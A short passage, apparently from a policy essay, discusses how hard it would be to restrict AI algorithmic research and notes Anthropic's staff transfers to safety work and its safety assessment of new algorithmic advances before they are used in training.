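Such restrictions would be hard to enforce. An inspector can find a data centre, but a small team with eight chips looks like any other software project, and researchers who leave a company take their ideas with them. Restrictions would be more practical inside the few companies that run the largest experiments, where evaluators could check how many chips and staff work on pretraining methods. Anthropic's transfers of staff to safety work are already a partial step towards this. Its new safety assessment of algorithmic advances doesn't restrict the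 research itself, because it applies only once an advance exists, before Anthropic uses it in training.
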